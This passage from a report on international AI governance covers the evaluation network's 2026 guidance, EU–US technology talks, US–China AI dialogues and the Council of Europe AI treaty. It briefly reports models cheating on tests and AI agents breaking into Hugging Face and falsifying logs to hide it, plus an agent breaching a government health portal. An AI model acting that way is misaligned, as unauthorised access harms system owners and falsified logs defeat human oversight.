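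The best defense of the Network is that it was meant to improve measurement, and others can use its methods to enforce rules. For example, the EU AI Office is both a member and a regulator. Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, evaluations have to be valid and reproducible, which are the qualities that the joint exercises examined. The methods help the EU more than they help a member whose law gives it no access to models.

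### The American role and a new name

The US chaired the Network at its launch, two months before President Trump took office, and stayed in it after the administration changed. The Australian government (2025) lists US representatives, but none from Kenya, among the participants at the directors' meeting in Vancouver in July 2025. However, the US did not take part in the agent exercise that the Network published there.

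In December 2025 the US institute, by then called CAISI, hosted the Network's members in San Diego. The Network dropped "safety" from its name, as the British and American institutes had already done, and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). The UK became Network Coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the changes as a response to the pace of AI development. Narayan, the British AI minister, spoke mainly about trust and the benefits of AI.

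Two months later, American officials said in NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) that CAISI took part to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". They also promised to keep advocating for US interests. The 2024 mission statement, by contrast, mentioned sharing the benefits of AI with countries at all stages of development.

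The Network has depended less on American leadership than its launch suggested. Singapore and the UK led the later tests, and the work continued after the US government lost interest in the slogan "AI safety". The US still has considerable influence, though, because the members' guidance draws heavily on a NIST document about benchmark testing. The guidance also refers to a joint paper by the UK and US institutes on how to read test logs, which is better evidence of their continued cooperation than ministers' general remarks. American developers would be harder for the Network to replace than American leadership, because its members need to test those developers' models.

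### The guidance of July 2026

After the San Diego meeting, the members listed eight points on which they agreed. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, these include that testers should state their purpose in advance, report how uncertain their results are, and give enough detail for others to repeat the work. Members had not settled how much to publish when a test reveals a dangerous ability, or what a tester with little money should do first.

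They met again in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first full guidance, which the Australian government's *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) dates to 24 July. The guidance is for third-party evaluators, organisations that test models for governments and businesses. It covers existing tests that a computer can mark, and much of the advice addresses problems from the pilot.

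NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026) distinguishes between scoring an answer and getting the model to produce it. Testers comparing models should always score them the same way, but whether they should also use the same prompts depends on the purpose. A tester who wants to know how one prompt affects several models should keep it fixed, while one who wants to find the most each model can do may need to adapt it. By this standard, the three different prompts for SQuAD 2.0 were all legitimate, as long as nobody read the scores as a ranking.

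If a tester keeps adjusting a prompt until the model does well on certain questions, the score on those questions will exaggerate the model's ability. The members recommend dividing the questions into separate sets. As a rule of thumb, a tester examines two to five questions, uses 70% to 80% for adjusting the prompts and settings, and saves the remaining 20% to 30% for the final score. Testers should also start with small trial runs, keep complete logs, and record the model's version and settings. They should read some of the answers themselves in case the model has cheated, for example by looking up the solutions online.

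The guidance doesn't cover tests of safeguards, agents, expert skills, how a model tends to behave, or how much it helps people do things they otherwise could not. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results. The guidance is useful to a new organisation running its first benchmark, but these exclusions limit its help in judging the severe risks that ministers named at Seoul in 2024.

Members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Canada's institute has argued for openness about methods, except for dangerous material such as cyber datasets, and France's has written advice for testers with few resources. The joint tests seem to have slowed or moved out of public view. As of November 2026, Adan and colleagues had found none published since the July 2025 agent exercise.

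## The EU–US Trade and Technology Council and AI

In June 2021, before either had a body for testing AI, the EU and the US set up the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) to cooperate on new technologies, especially AI, 6G networks and semiconductors. By spring 2024 the EU was passing a binding AI law and the US was not, so the TTC shows how far partners can coordinate when only one plans to regulate.

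### What the TTC could decide

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-EU Trade and Technology Council*, a briefing for American legislators, calls the TTC a "high-level forum". European commissioners Margrethe Vestager (competition) and Valdis Dombrovskis (trade) chaired it for the EU, and Antony Blinken, Gina Raimondo and US Trade Representative Katherine Tai chaired it for the US. The chairs met about twice a year, and working groups of officials and outside experts did the detailed work.

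The chairs could act quickly because Congress had no formal role in approving their agreements, but they could not change statutes in the US or the EU. They could publish joint documents, assign work to their own departments, and coordinate their use of existing powers.

The White House's *U.S.-EU Joint Statement of the Trade and Technology Council* (2024), from the last meeting, credits the TTC with helping to keep US and EU export restrictions on Russia aligned. Officials told each other which export licences they had granted or refused, and they kept a common list of goods to watch. The TTC could coordinate well when both governments wanted much the same rules, as they did on Russia, so its format alone doesn't explain why it achieved less on AI.

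### What the ministers agreed in Leuven

The TTC held its sixth meeting in Leuven, Belgium, on 4 and 5 April 2024, three days after the US and the UK signed their memorandum. Officials played down the prospect of concrete results as it opened, according to *Trade and Technology Council summit opens as officials temper expectations on deliverables* (Ward, 2024). Tai told reporters that judging the TTC by what it delivered every six months "completely misses the point".

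The main new AI commitment was a Dialogue between the EU AI Office and the US AI Safety Institute. Their leaders had already briefed each other on their mandates. The two bodies agreed to exchange scientific information on topics such as benchmarks, potential risks and future technological trends.

The ministers also reaffirmed a joint roadmap from December 2022 on tools for evaluating AI and managing its risks, which they called essential to "minimize divergence as appropriate" between their regulatory systems. Under that wording, each side could decide how much divergence to accept. They aimed for interoperability, and neither side promised to adopt the other's rules.

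The roadmap's most tangible product was a shared vocabulary. According to the Trade and Technology Council's *Joint TTC Roadmap* (2022), common terms would help both sides develop standards and policies and decide who was responsible for what. A group of six experts, three of them from NIST, published 65 definitions in May 2023 and invited comments that autumn. The group added 13 terms and amended 24 for the Leuven meeting.

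The Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* reports that 24 of the original terms drew no comments in the 34 contributions received, and cites this as evidence of "an emerging consensus". With so few contributions, the lack of comments could equally mean that nobody was interested in those terms.

The experts took some of the most important definitions in the EU–US list from elsewhere, including "AI system" from the OECD, a multilateral body, and "deep fake" from the EU's AI Act. The list was therefore not a model for the OECD or the AI Act on these terms.

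### One term, two meanings

The experts behind the 2024 list dealt with the difference between the European and American definitions of "trustworthy AI" by including both, which shows the limits of a shared definition. The list defines trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust, three components that come from a European Commission expert group. It then adds the characteristics in NIST's guidance on AI risk, including reliability, security, transparency, privacy and fairness.

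The NTIA's *Glossary of Terms* defines trustworthy AI by NIST's criteria and leaves out the three European components in the joint EU–US list. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, knew about the list, because it cites the 2023 edition in connection with "accountability". The experts amended the entry on trustworthy AI in 2024, so the agency may not have had the final wording, but it still chose a domestic source for this term.

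Suppose a company sells accurate, secure and explainable software that ranks job applicants. It has managed the software's harmful biases but has not completed the paperwork that European law requires. The software could meet every criterion in the American glossary and still fail the joint definition because it is not lawful.

Even if the EU and the US adopted the joint definition word for word, they could disagree about whether the same software meets it. The definition requires compliance with "all applicable laws", which differ between jurisdictions, so software that is lawful in Texas could be unlawful in Spain.

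### Why the EU got a dialogue and the UK got joint tests

The US and the UK had promised joint testing, and their institutes published two joint evaluations by the end of 2024. The EU and the US had promised only to exchange information, and the Dialogue had produced no comparable public work by then.

The Leuven statement does not explain the difference, but other sources suggest possible reasons. The AI Office was to enforce the AI Act, while the British institute had no regulatory powers. Science|Business (2024) reported that AI regulation had become contentious in transatlantic trade and that some critics thought the Act hindered free trade in technology.

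American companies had their own reasons to support talks about rules. The Business Roundtable (2024), an association of American chief executives, said the TTC could limit trade disruption from different approaches to regulating technology. CCIA (2024), a trade association for technology companies, welcomed the promise of closer cooperation on AI as a step towards alignment, but neither group's statement was about testing unreleased models.

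The TTC's habit of avoiding disputes probably mattered too. *Trade & Technology Council Aims at AI*, an article in the trade newsletter WTTL, said the Leuven meeting polished areas of common interest "while softpedaling longstanding areas of disagreement". The joint statement supports this, since its passage on AI does not name the AI Act, which the European Parliament had passed the month before. Both sides had to accept every sentence of the statement, so the easiest way to handle a dispute was to leave it out.

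These facts may explain the missing joint tests, but this is an inference. A developer that gave the US institute an unreleased model would have good reason to object if the results went to the AI Office, because it would be giving evidence to a body that might later fine it. The US institute depended on developers' consent, so it could not easily override the objection. The AI Office did take part in joint cyber tests through the Network in 2025, but these used models whose weights were already public, so no developer had to trust the office with confidential information.

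Another, simpler explanation is that the AI Office may not have been ready to test anything. In April 2024 it was a new organisation, and the AI Act was not yet in force.

### What the Dialogue produced

The two bodies opened the Dialogue in Washington on 11 July 2024. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute and European AI Office Hold Technical Dialogue* (2024) reports that their directors, Elizabeth Kelly and Lucilla Sioli, led a discussion of best practices and key risks. The three main topics were watermarking and other ways of authenticating AI-generated content, governments' computing infrastructure, and AI for the good of society, specifically weather modelling. Attendees included experts from the US Department of Energy and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts.

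Weather forecasting was quite different from the benchmarks and future trends in the Leuven text. It is a useful subject for cooperation, and the EU and the US have little to argue about there, even though the US has no law comparable to the EU's. Both sides said they were interested in exploring and promoting good watermarking tools, but NIST mentions no joint test, deadline or common standard in its account.

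Even on watermarking, the EU and US had not settled exactly which content concerned them. President Biden's 2023 order on AI defined "synthetic content" to include text that algorithms had generated or significantly altered, as Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute releases its first synthetic content guidance report* explains. The joint list's definition of "deep fake" covers only images, audio and video that resemble something real and would falsely seem authentic. A news article written by AI is therefore synthetic content but not a deep fake. A government could reasonably regulate either category, but a tool designed for one may be useless for the other.

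A larger group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, soon took up synthetic content as one of the three main topics of its first meeting in November 2024. The European Commission later supported the Network's *Research Agenda on Risks from Synthetic Content*. The EU–US talks may have helped to prepare this work, but the idea of a network did not come from the Dialogue, since the Seoul summit had already called for one in May.

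### The end of the meetings

The TTC did not meet again. Its schedule called for at least one meeting in late 2024 or early 2025, according to *Trade and Technology Council's Future in Question under Trump* (2025), an analysis by PISM, a Polish foreign policy institute. Part of that period was before President Trump returned to office in January 2025, so his administration cannot fully explain the missed meeting.

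In March 2025 PISM thought the TTC might survive at a lower rank, dealing with uncontroversial topics such as supply chains. It doubted that Trump would have much use for the forum, because he was mainly interested in general trade policy, which the TTC did not cover. In June 2026, *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies*, published by the Washington think tank ITIF, listed the TTC among transatlantic efforts that had ended in failure "after reams of meetings".

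*Adaptation or Atrophy*, an earlier assessment published in 2024 by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, was less harsh. It found that the TTC had mostly failed to produce groundbreaking results but was a useful link between officials. The weakness of such a link is that it depends on both governments continuing to send officials to take part.

### From shared terms to threats of tariffs

From 2025 the US and the EU argued about European digital rules as a trade issue. The US objected mainly to the Digital Markets Act, which limits how the largest platforms use their market power, and the Digital Services Act, which requires platforms to act against illegal content. It also objected to European countries' taxes on digital services.

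In February 2025 Trump ordered the US Trade Representative to scrutinise these laws and taxes, according to Mondaq's *The EU’s Upcoming Tech Sovereignty Regulations Could Further Disrupt US-EU Trade Negotiations*. A deal that July capped American tariffs on most EU goods at 15% but did not settle the dispute. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, hinted that the US would lower its 50% tariffs on steel and aluminium only if the EU relaxed its digital rules. The EU regarded this as a violation of the deal.

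In December 2025 the US trade office threatened fees and restrictions on European service companies. TechRadar's *EU gears up for even more tough tech enforcement in 2026* reports that the office named several that had benefited from access to the American market, including SAP, Spotify and the AI developer Mistral. The US also imposed travel restrictions on Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had attended the Leuven meeting.

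The two sides were still talking in April 2026, when Jamieson Greer, the US Trade Representative, said his government was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the Commission "really for the first time ever". That seems to conflict with the European Commission's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council*, according to which the two sides had set up a separate dialogue on competition policy in technology alongside the TTC. Perhaps the earlier talks never covered the Act itself.

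On 23 July 2026 the Commission fined Google €890 million under the Digital Markets Act. The next day Trump announced that he would open an investigation under Section 301, a US trade law provision that allows tariffs in response to unfair foreign practices, and wrote that the penalties would be "entirely reversed". A new investigation would take months, according to Mason in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine*.

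On 25 November 2026 the US trade office proposed a tariff of up to 15% on EU goods, also under Section 301. The National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026) explains that the proposal followed a separate investigation of excess manufacturing capacity, not of digital rules. Two days later, Raw Story's *'Tide is turning'* (2026) cited a Politico report that European leaders were open to a fight with Trump over a digital tax.

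### The argument about discrimination

The American government holds that the EU uses regulation to take money from successful American companies. David Sacks, then a White House official, called the Digital Services Act "almost like a digital speed trap" and compared it to a tariff, according to The Indian Express' *Europe worries about another Trump blowup, this one on tech* (2026). Republicans in Congress also complained that the Digital Markets Act's strictest duties did not apply to the Chinese retailers Temu and AliExpress.

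The Commission replies that it has a sovereign right to regulate economic activity in the EU and applies its rules without discrimination. InfoCom's *Επιστολή 25 βουλευτών ζητά εμπορική αντίδραση των ΗΠΑ για τον DMA* (2026), a Greek report on the members' letter, notes that whether the law covers a company depends on how many users it has in Europe. Of the seven companies the letter mentions, six are American and one, TikTok's owner ByteDance, is Chinese. Because most of the largest platforms are American, a rule based on size will mostly affect American companies, and the burden on them, though real, does not prove that the EU chose them for their nationality.

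The AI Act has not been at the centre of this dispute. But Google and Meta, which build frontier models, are already in conflict with the Commission over other laws, and the Commission would probably face the same accusation if it fined an American developer under the AI Act. The threat against Mistral also shows that European AI companies could be harmed by a dispute about search engines and app stores.

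Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said in July 2026 that there was considerable room for closer cooperation on digital matters, as long as each side respected the other's regulatory autonomy. The TTC had worked on much the same terms. The Trump administration now wanted the EU to change its rules.

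## The US–China talks, from Geneva in 2024 to the dialogue of 2026

Unlike the US and the EU, which argued about rules, the US and China regard each other's AI models as a military threat. Their companies build most of the world's leading models, so a deal between the two governments could cover more frontier developers than any agreement among allies. In 2024 they held one round of official AI talks and agreed on one sentence about nuclear weapons. Their next official dialogue on AI came in September 2026.

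### From Woodside to Geneva

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met at Woodside, California, on 15 November 2023, two weeks after both countries had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI. Arranging a meeting took six months. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, and Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, agreed in Bangkok in January to hold it in the spring, and Blinken confirmed the plan in Beijing in April.

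The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Two technology policy specialists, Tarun Chhabra of the White House National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department, led the American side. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which also included officials from ministries that deal with science and industry. Before the meeting, American officials told reporters not to expect a joint result and said that US restrictions on technology were not up for negotiation.

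The two governments published separate accounts that have little in common. The Americans called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said they had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese government said it had objected sternly to American restrictions on China's AI industry and argued that the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. Neither side reported an agreement.

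Washington wanted to discuss how advanced AI systems might be misused or escape control, and to keep chips out of the talks. Beijing saw chips as part of the same subject. A Chinese negotiator could fairly argue that a government trying to slow down another country's AI industry is not well placed to ask it for help with AI safety. It also didn't help that Biden announced higher tariffs on Chinese electric cars, semiconductors and other goods on the day of the talks.

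In the following months, officials mentioned a second round, but it did not take place before Biden left office. Neither government gave a full explanation. A second meeting needed an agenda that both wanted, and Geneva had not produced one. By the summer, Chinese officials also had to consider that an American promise might not outlast the November election. The two governments found it easier to cooperate at the UN, where each supported the other's General Assembly resolution on AI that year.

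### The experts who met first

Chinese and Western experts had been discussing these subjects for years. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing had run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. The Financial Times reported that staff from American AI companies met Chinese experts privately in Geneva in 2023, with the knowledge of both governments.

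Another series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, brought together Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao and others. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed "red lines" that no AI system should cross. For example, a system should not be able to copy or improve itself without human approval, and it should not greatly help someone design weapons of mass destruction.

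The official accounts of Geneva, two months later, include none of these red lines, so the scientists' direct influence seems to have been small. Expert influence is more plausible for military AI, which the Brookings–Tsinghua group had been working on for five years when Biden and Xi took it up in Lima. Unofficial talks let people with government contacts try out ideas without any official having to defend them. But the timing alone does not show that the presidents got their wording from the experts.

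### One sentence on nuclear weapons

Biden and Xi held their last meeting of Biden's presidency in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024. They affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and agreed to weigh the risks of military AI carefully and to develop it prudently and responsibly. Both governments included these points in their separate accounts of the meeting, but they did not sign a joint document, so the statement is less formal than even a memorandum of understanding.

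The US had already promised something similar on its own in its 2022 nuclear policy review, when it committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision about nuclear weapons. Britain and France had made comparable commitments. In May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same, so what was new in Lima was China's agreement.

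The Lima sentence covers less than the American policy does, because it concerns the decision to use a weapon but not the information on which a leader bases that decision. Suppose an AI system that analyses satellite data reports incoming missiles, and the president has ten minutes to respond. If the report is false and the president orders a launch, a human has kept control of the decision, but the result is still a nuclear war. In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported American missiles that did not exist, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it to be a false alarm. An officer who had been taught that the system was nearly always right might have found it harder to make that judgment.

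The sentence also leaves out conventional weapons, cyberattacks on the networks that control nuclear forces, and every other nuclear power. It doesn't define "human control", which could mean that a leader weighs the evidence and chooses, or only that someone presses a button when a machine recommends it.

Neither government can check whether the other is keeping its promise. Satellites and inspectors can count missile silos, but software that advises a commander is not visible from outside, and a technician can change it overnight. An inspector would need to see the command system itself, including weaknesses that an enemy could exploit, which no nuclear power would allow. Biden and Xi also did not set up a meeting or working group to follow up.

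The statement may not need much verification to be useful, because leaders have strong reasons of their own not to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Each side also benefits from hearing that the other agrees, and officials can cite the public position if a general proposes more automation. The statement also showed that China could agree with the US on a specific limit to military AI, six months after the Geneva talks had produced nothing.

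Critics can use the same reasoning against the Lima statement. If neither country planned to automate the decision, the promise required no concession and changed nothing. The more likely danger is that commanders will gradually come to depend on automated warnings and advice, which the Lima sentence allows. The statement was worth having mainly as a starting point for talks about warning systems, but those talks did not happen under Biden.

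### What a chip can buy

The US first restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them in October 2022. It tightened the rules in October 2023, a month before the Woodside meeting, and again on 2 December 2024, sixteen days after the Lima meeting.

Developers train frontier models on thousands of these chips, so whoever controls the supply can slow a rival down. Chips were therefore the concession China wanted most and Washington was least willing to make. American officials regarded their lead as a matter of security, and selling the chips would have reduced it. If China accepted limits on the most capable models while its developers were behind, it might stay behind permanently.

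Fear of losing the race also limits cooperation unrelated to chips. When two governments compare their tests for dangerous capabilities, each reveals what it knows how to look for, and a detailed accident report may reveal what a secret model can do. The US and the UK could accept some of this exposure because they were allies. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, points out in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the US is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Both countries therefore have a reason to keep racing.

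Supporters of the controls argue that a comfortable lead would allow American companies to slow down for safety. In November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent instead called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers were using. But according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he also said that China was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to build its own. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it does catch up, the US will have less to offer in exchange for a safety agreement.

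### A world organisation in Shanghai

In July 2025 China proposed a way for countries to cooperate on AI without depending on the US. Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai that countries should set up a World AI Cooperation Organisation, and China suggested basing it in the city. Li warned that AI could become exclusive to a few countries and companies. Three days earlier, the Trump administration had published an AI action plan titled "Winning the Race".

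Xi promoted the organisation again that autumn, at a summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) in South Korea. The idea is attractive to governments that have no frontier developer and want access to the technology. It also suits China, which was absent from the group at Bletchley that discussed testing unreleased models and from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. As host, China would have strong influence over the agenda.

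China presents its plans as compatible with the UN, but a separate body could compete with the UN for members' attention. Beijing still backs the UN in public. In September 2026 Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said the UN should have the central role in a fairer system of AI governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. He described the dialogue with Washington as a pathway towards that system. The Trump administration, by contrast, rejects what it calls "globalist regulation", so the two governments can easily agree only on a bilateral deal.

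### Trade negotiators take over

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026). On 20 September, Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, held a dialogue on AI in New York during trade negotiations.

Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, called the 2026 dialogue the two countries' first on AI, although their officials had met in Geneva two years before. The Chinese commerce ministry, in a statement reproduced in Wallstreetcn's *商务部*, more narrowly called it the first meeting on AI within the framework for trade talks.

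Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva talks, while Bessent and He, the two men in charge of tariffs, led the new ones. They had more authority than the officials in Geneva, and they could trade concessions on one subject for concessions on another. But an AI dialogue that depends on trade negotiators may stop when trade relations go wrong, as the US–UK Technology Prosperity Deal already had.

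Xi visited the White House on 24 September. The US then announced that the two countries would establish a communication channel for AI incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The dialogue would cover risks and benefits and meet by November.

The two governments use different names for the dialogue. The White House said that both leaders had agreed on the term "super intelligence", which Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Guo called it an intergovernmental dialogue on artificial intelligence. After the leaders met again in November, Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported in *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) that Trump spoke of super intelligence and Xi of artificial intelligence.

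The name is probably their smallest difference, since the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. The two sides also emphasise different purposes. Bessent said that future talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups. In China's account of the September meeting, reported by Stan (2026) in *‘Always under human control’*, Xi proposed working together to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI. Guo added that the dialogue was based on respect, fairness and reciprocity. Beijing can use the same principles to object to export controls, so the argument from Geneva could easily recur in the new dialogue.

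### What would count as an incident

The channel is meant to stop a serious AI incident from escalating. The White House set no date for it to open, and neither side has specified which incidents it covers or what information they would share, as InfoCom noted.

Recent events show why the governments might want one. In July 2026, during a safety exercise, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later reported that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. If an American agent breached a Chinese ministry's systems, Beijing might mistake it for an attack by the US government.

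Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that an agent's unauthorised access to systems in the other country would be a likely trigger for a warning. He said each government would first need a domestic system that requires large AI companies to report serious incidents, because it can't pass on a warning it hasn't received. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to warrant one, and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages.

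The experts VOA interviewed did not all set the same threshold for incidents. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. This threshold is higher than Triolo's, and the agents' break-in at Hugging Face might not have met it. Chan's Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson distinguished accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks, and said that news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

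Sisson's distinction is also the hardest thing to establish through the channel. A government that had ordered an attack could use the channel to call it an accident, and the other side could not check independently. Still, Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, when they trusted each other no more than Washington and Beijing do now. Even a message that might be false can allow time for an investigation, and if a government lied once, the other side would ignore its next warning.

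McGuire thought the modest results of the September summit might be close to the most that current relations would allow. Bessent was more ambitious, saying on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Two weeks later, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri argued in the Chinese business outlet Caixin that the governments should next discuss what developers must do before they release a system (*中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, 2026). Exchanging testing methods would be easier, because each government could still decide what to require of its own companies.

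### Shenzhen and the military promise

Trump and Xi met for the third time that year on 19 November, at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent announced on CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI.

He first said that under the agreement humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that the technology makes, and later that no major military operation should begin without a human being involved. The second version would let a drone choose its own targets during a battle as long as a person had ordered the operation, which the first would not allow. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech article, asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole, a question the American government has not answered.

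China did not confirm either version in its account. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". He did not mention armed forces. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the military agreement does not appear in any written statement from the talks.

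The Shenzhen promise is broader than the one from Lima, but the evidence for it is weaker. In Lima, Biden and Xi made a promise only about nuclear weapons, and both governments put it in writing. The Shenzhen promise covers all major military operations, but the only source for it is a television interview with an American minister. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor either promise.

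Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments specify which decisions must stay with people. Specifying those decisions would be a useful task for the dialogue, since the phrase "a human being involved" rules out very little.

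Trump also told reporters on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. In September he had been reluctant to add any because he wanted to preserve the American lead. He did not say what the guardrails would be or when the two sides would negotiate them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### New chip rules, and a meeting due on 27 November

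Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. Until then, a company that could not import a chip could often rent time on one in a foreign data centre. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027.

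Bessent's department helped write the rule, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. He was therefore responsible both for talking to China about AI safety and for limiting its access to the technology. He saw no contradiction, and said keeping humans in charge of military operations had "nothing to do with competition". But the Chinese commerce ministry said the rule's restrictions violated the two presidents' understandings and warned of countermeasures.

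However, China did not retaliate immediately. On 24 November it extended its suspension of export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers need for chips and military equipment. The new rule had not ended the AI talks so far either, whereas in 2024 the dispute over chips had helped prevent a second meeting after Geneva. One reason may be that both leaders now had a trade truce to protect, which was due to run until 10 January 2027.

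The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported in *中美人工智慧對話 登場* that the officials' next AI dialogue was due on 27 November, and that the two teams had already held several rounds of discussion about the agenda and participants. It is unclear whether the meeting went ahead on that date, and no results are publicly known. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

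## The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. The Council describes the 36-article treaty as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. In December 2026 it was still not in force because too few of its signatories had ratified it. The understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi later reached in Shenzhen does not appear in any written statement.

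### An organisation separate from the EU

The Council of Europe is an organisation of 46 states, based in Strasbourg, that works on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is easily confused with the Council of the European Union, the EU body that voted on the Paris summit statement. Its members include all 27 EU countries and 19 others, among them the UK, Türkiye and Ukraine.

The Council of Europe drafts treaties, and each state decides whether to join them. Unlike the EU, it cannot pass a law that applies directly to companies in all its member states. The AI treaty has no court of its own, unlike the Council's best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, which has a court where people can sue their governments.

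Work on the treaty began in 2019 with a feasibility study. One option in the study was a framework convention, which sets out broad principles and gives states considerable freedom in applying them. The legal scholar Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, lists the study's three arguments for this form: detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to bind themselves, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

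The EU and eleven states outside the Council of Europe, including the US, Canada, Japan, Israel and Mexico, joined the negotiations. China did not take part.

### What a state has to do

The treaty text, published by the Council of Europe (2024), places its duties on states. They must apply seven principles to AI systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law:

- human dignity and individual autonomy
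- transparency and oversight
- accountability and responsibility
- equality and non-discrimination
- privacy and the protection of personal data
- reliability
- safe innovation, which here means letting developers test systems under a regulator's supervision

The more practical duties concern people affected by an AI system. Suppose a welfare office uses AI to help decide who gets a benefit and turns down an applicant. The state must ensure that the office has documented the system, that the applicant can get enough information to contest the decision, and that the applicant can complain to an authority. These duties apply only if the system can "significantly" affect human rights, and each state judges what is significant.

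States must also have measures to identify, assess and reduce risks. These should require testing before a system's first use, but only "where appropriate". Each state must consider whether to ban uses of AI that it finds incompatible with human rights, though it can decide to ban nothing.

A state may be able to do all this without passing a new law. The treaty repeatedly requires states to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with it confirms that existing laws may be enough. Measures can also be administrative or legally non-binding. According to the report, the treaty is not meant to create any new human rights. The drafters did harmonise terms to some extent by taking their definition of an AI system from the OECD, as the experts behind the EU–US list had done.

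### Reports and meetings

Each state must give one or more independent bodies the powers and resources to oversee compliance at home. Within two years of joining, and periodically after that, it must also report to a Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the states that have joined. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty and help settle disputes amicably. It has no fixed timetable, and its recommendations are not binding.

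The treaty provides for no fines or inspections. A state can leave on three to four months' notice, which is less than the six months in Hill's sample memoranda. A government that ignored its duties would still be breaking international law and would have to explain itself to the other parties in a report. But the pressure would be mostly political, as under a memorandum.

### The dispute over private companies

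The first public drafts, from June 2022 and early 2023, covered AI activities by both public bodies and private companies. They also gave individuals specific rights, such as having a human review a decision. According to Stoyanova, both features disappeared in the draft of July 2023. A month earlier, the Euractiv article *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023) had reported an American-led push to exclude private companies.

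By early 2024 the talks were at a stalemate. The US, Canada, Israel, Japan and the UK threatened not to sign a treaty that applied to private companies, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies*. They wanted an "opt-in", under which the treaty would cover a country's companies only if its government asked for this. The EU preferred an "opt-out", under which the treaty would cover companies unless their government objected.

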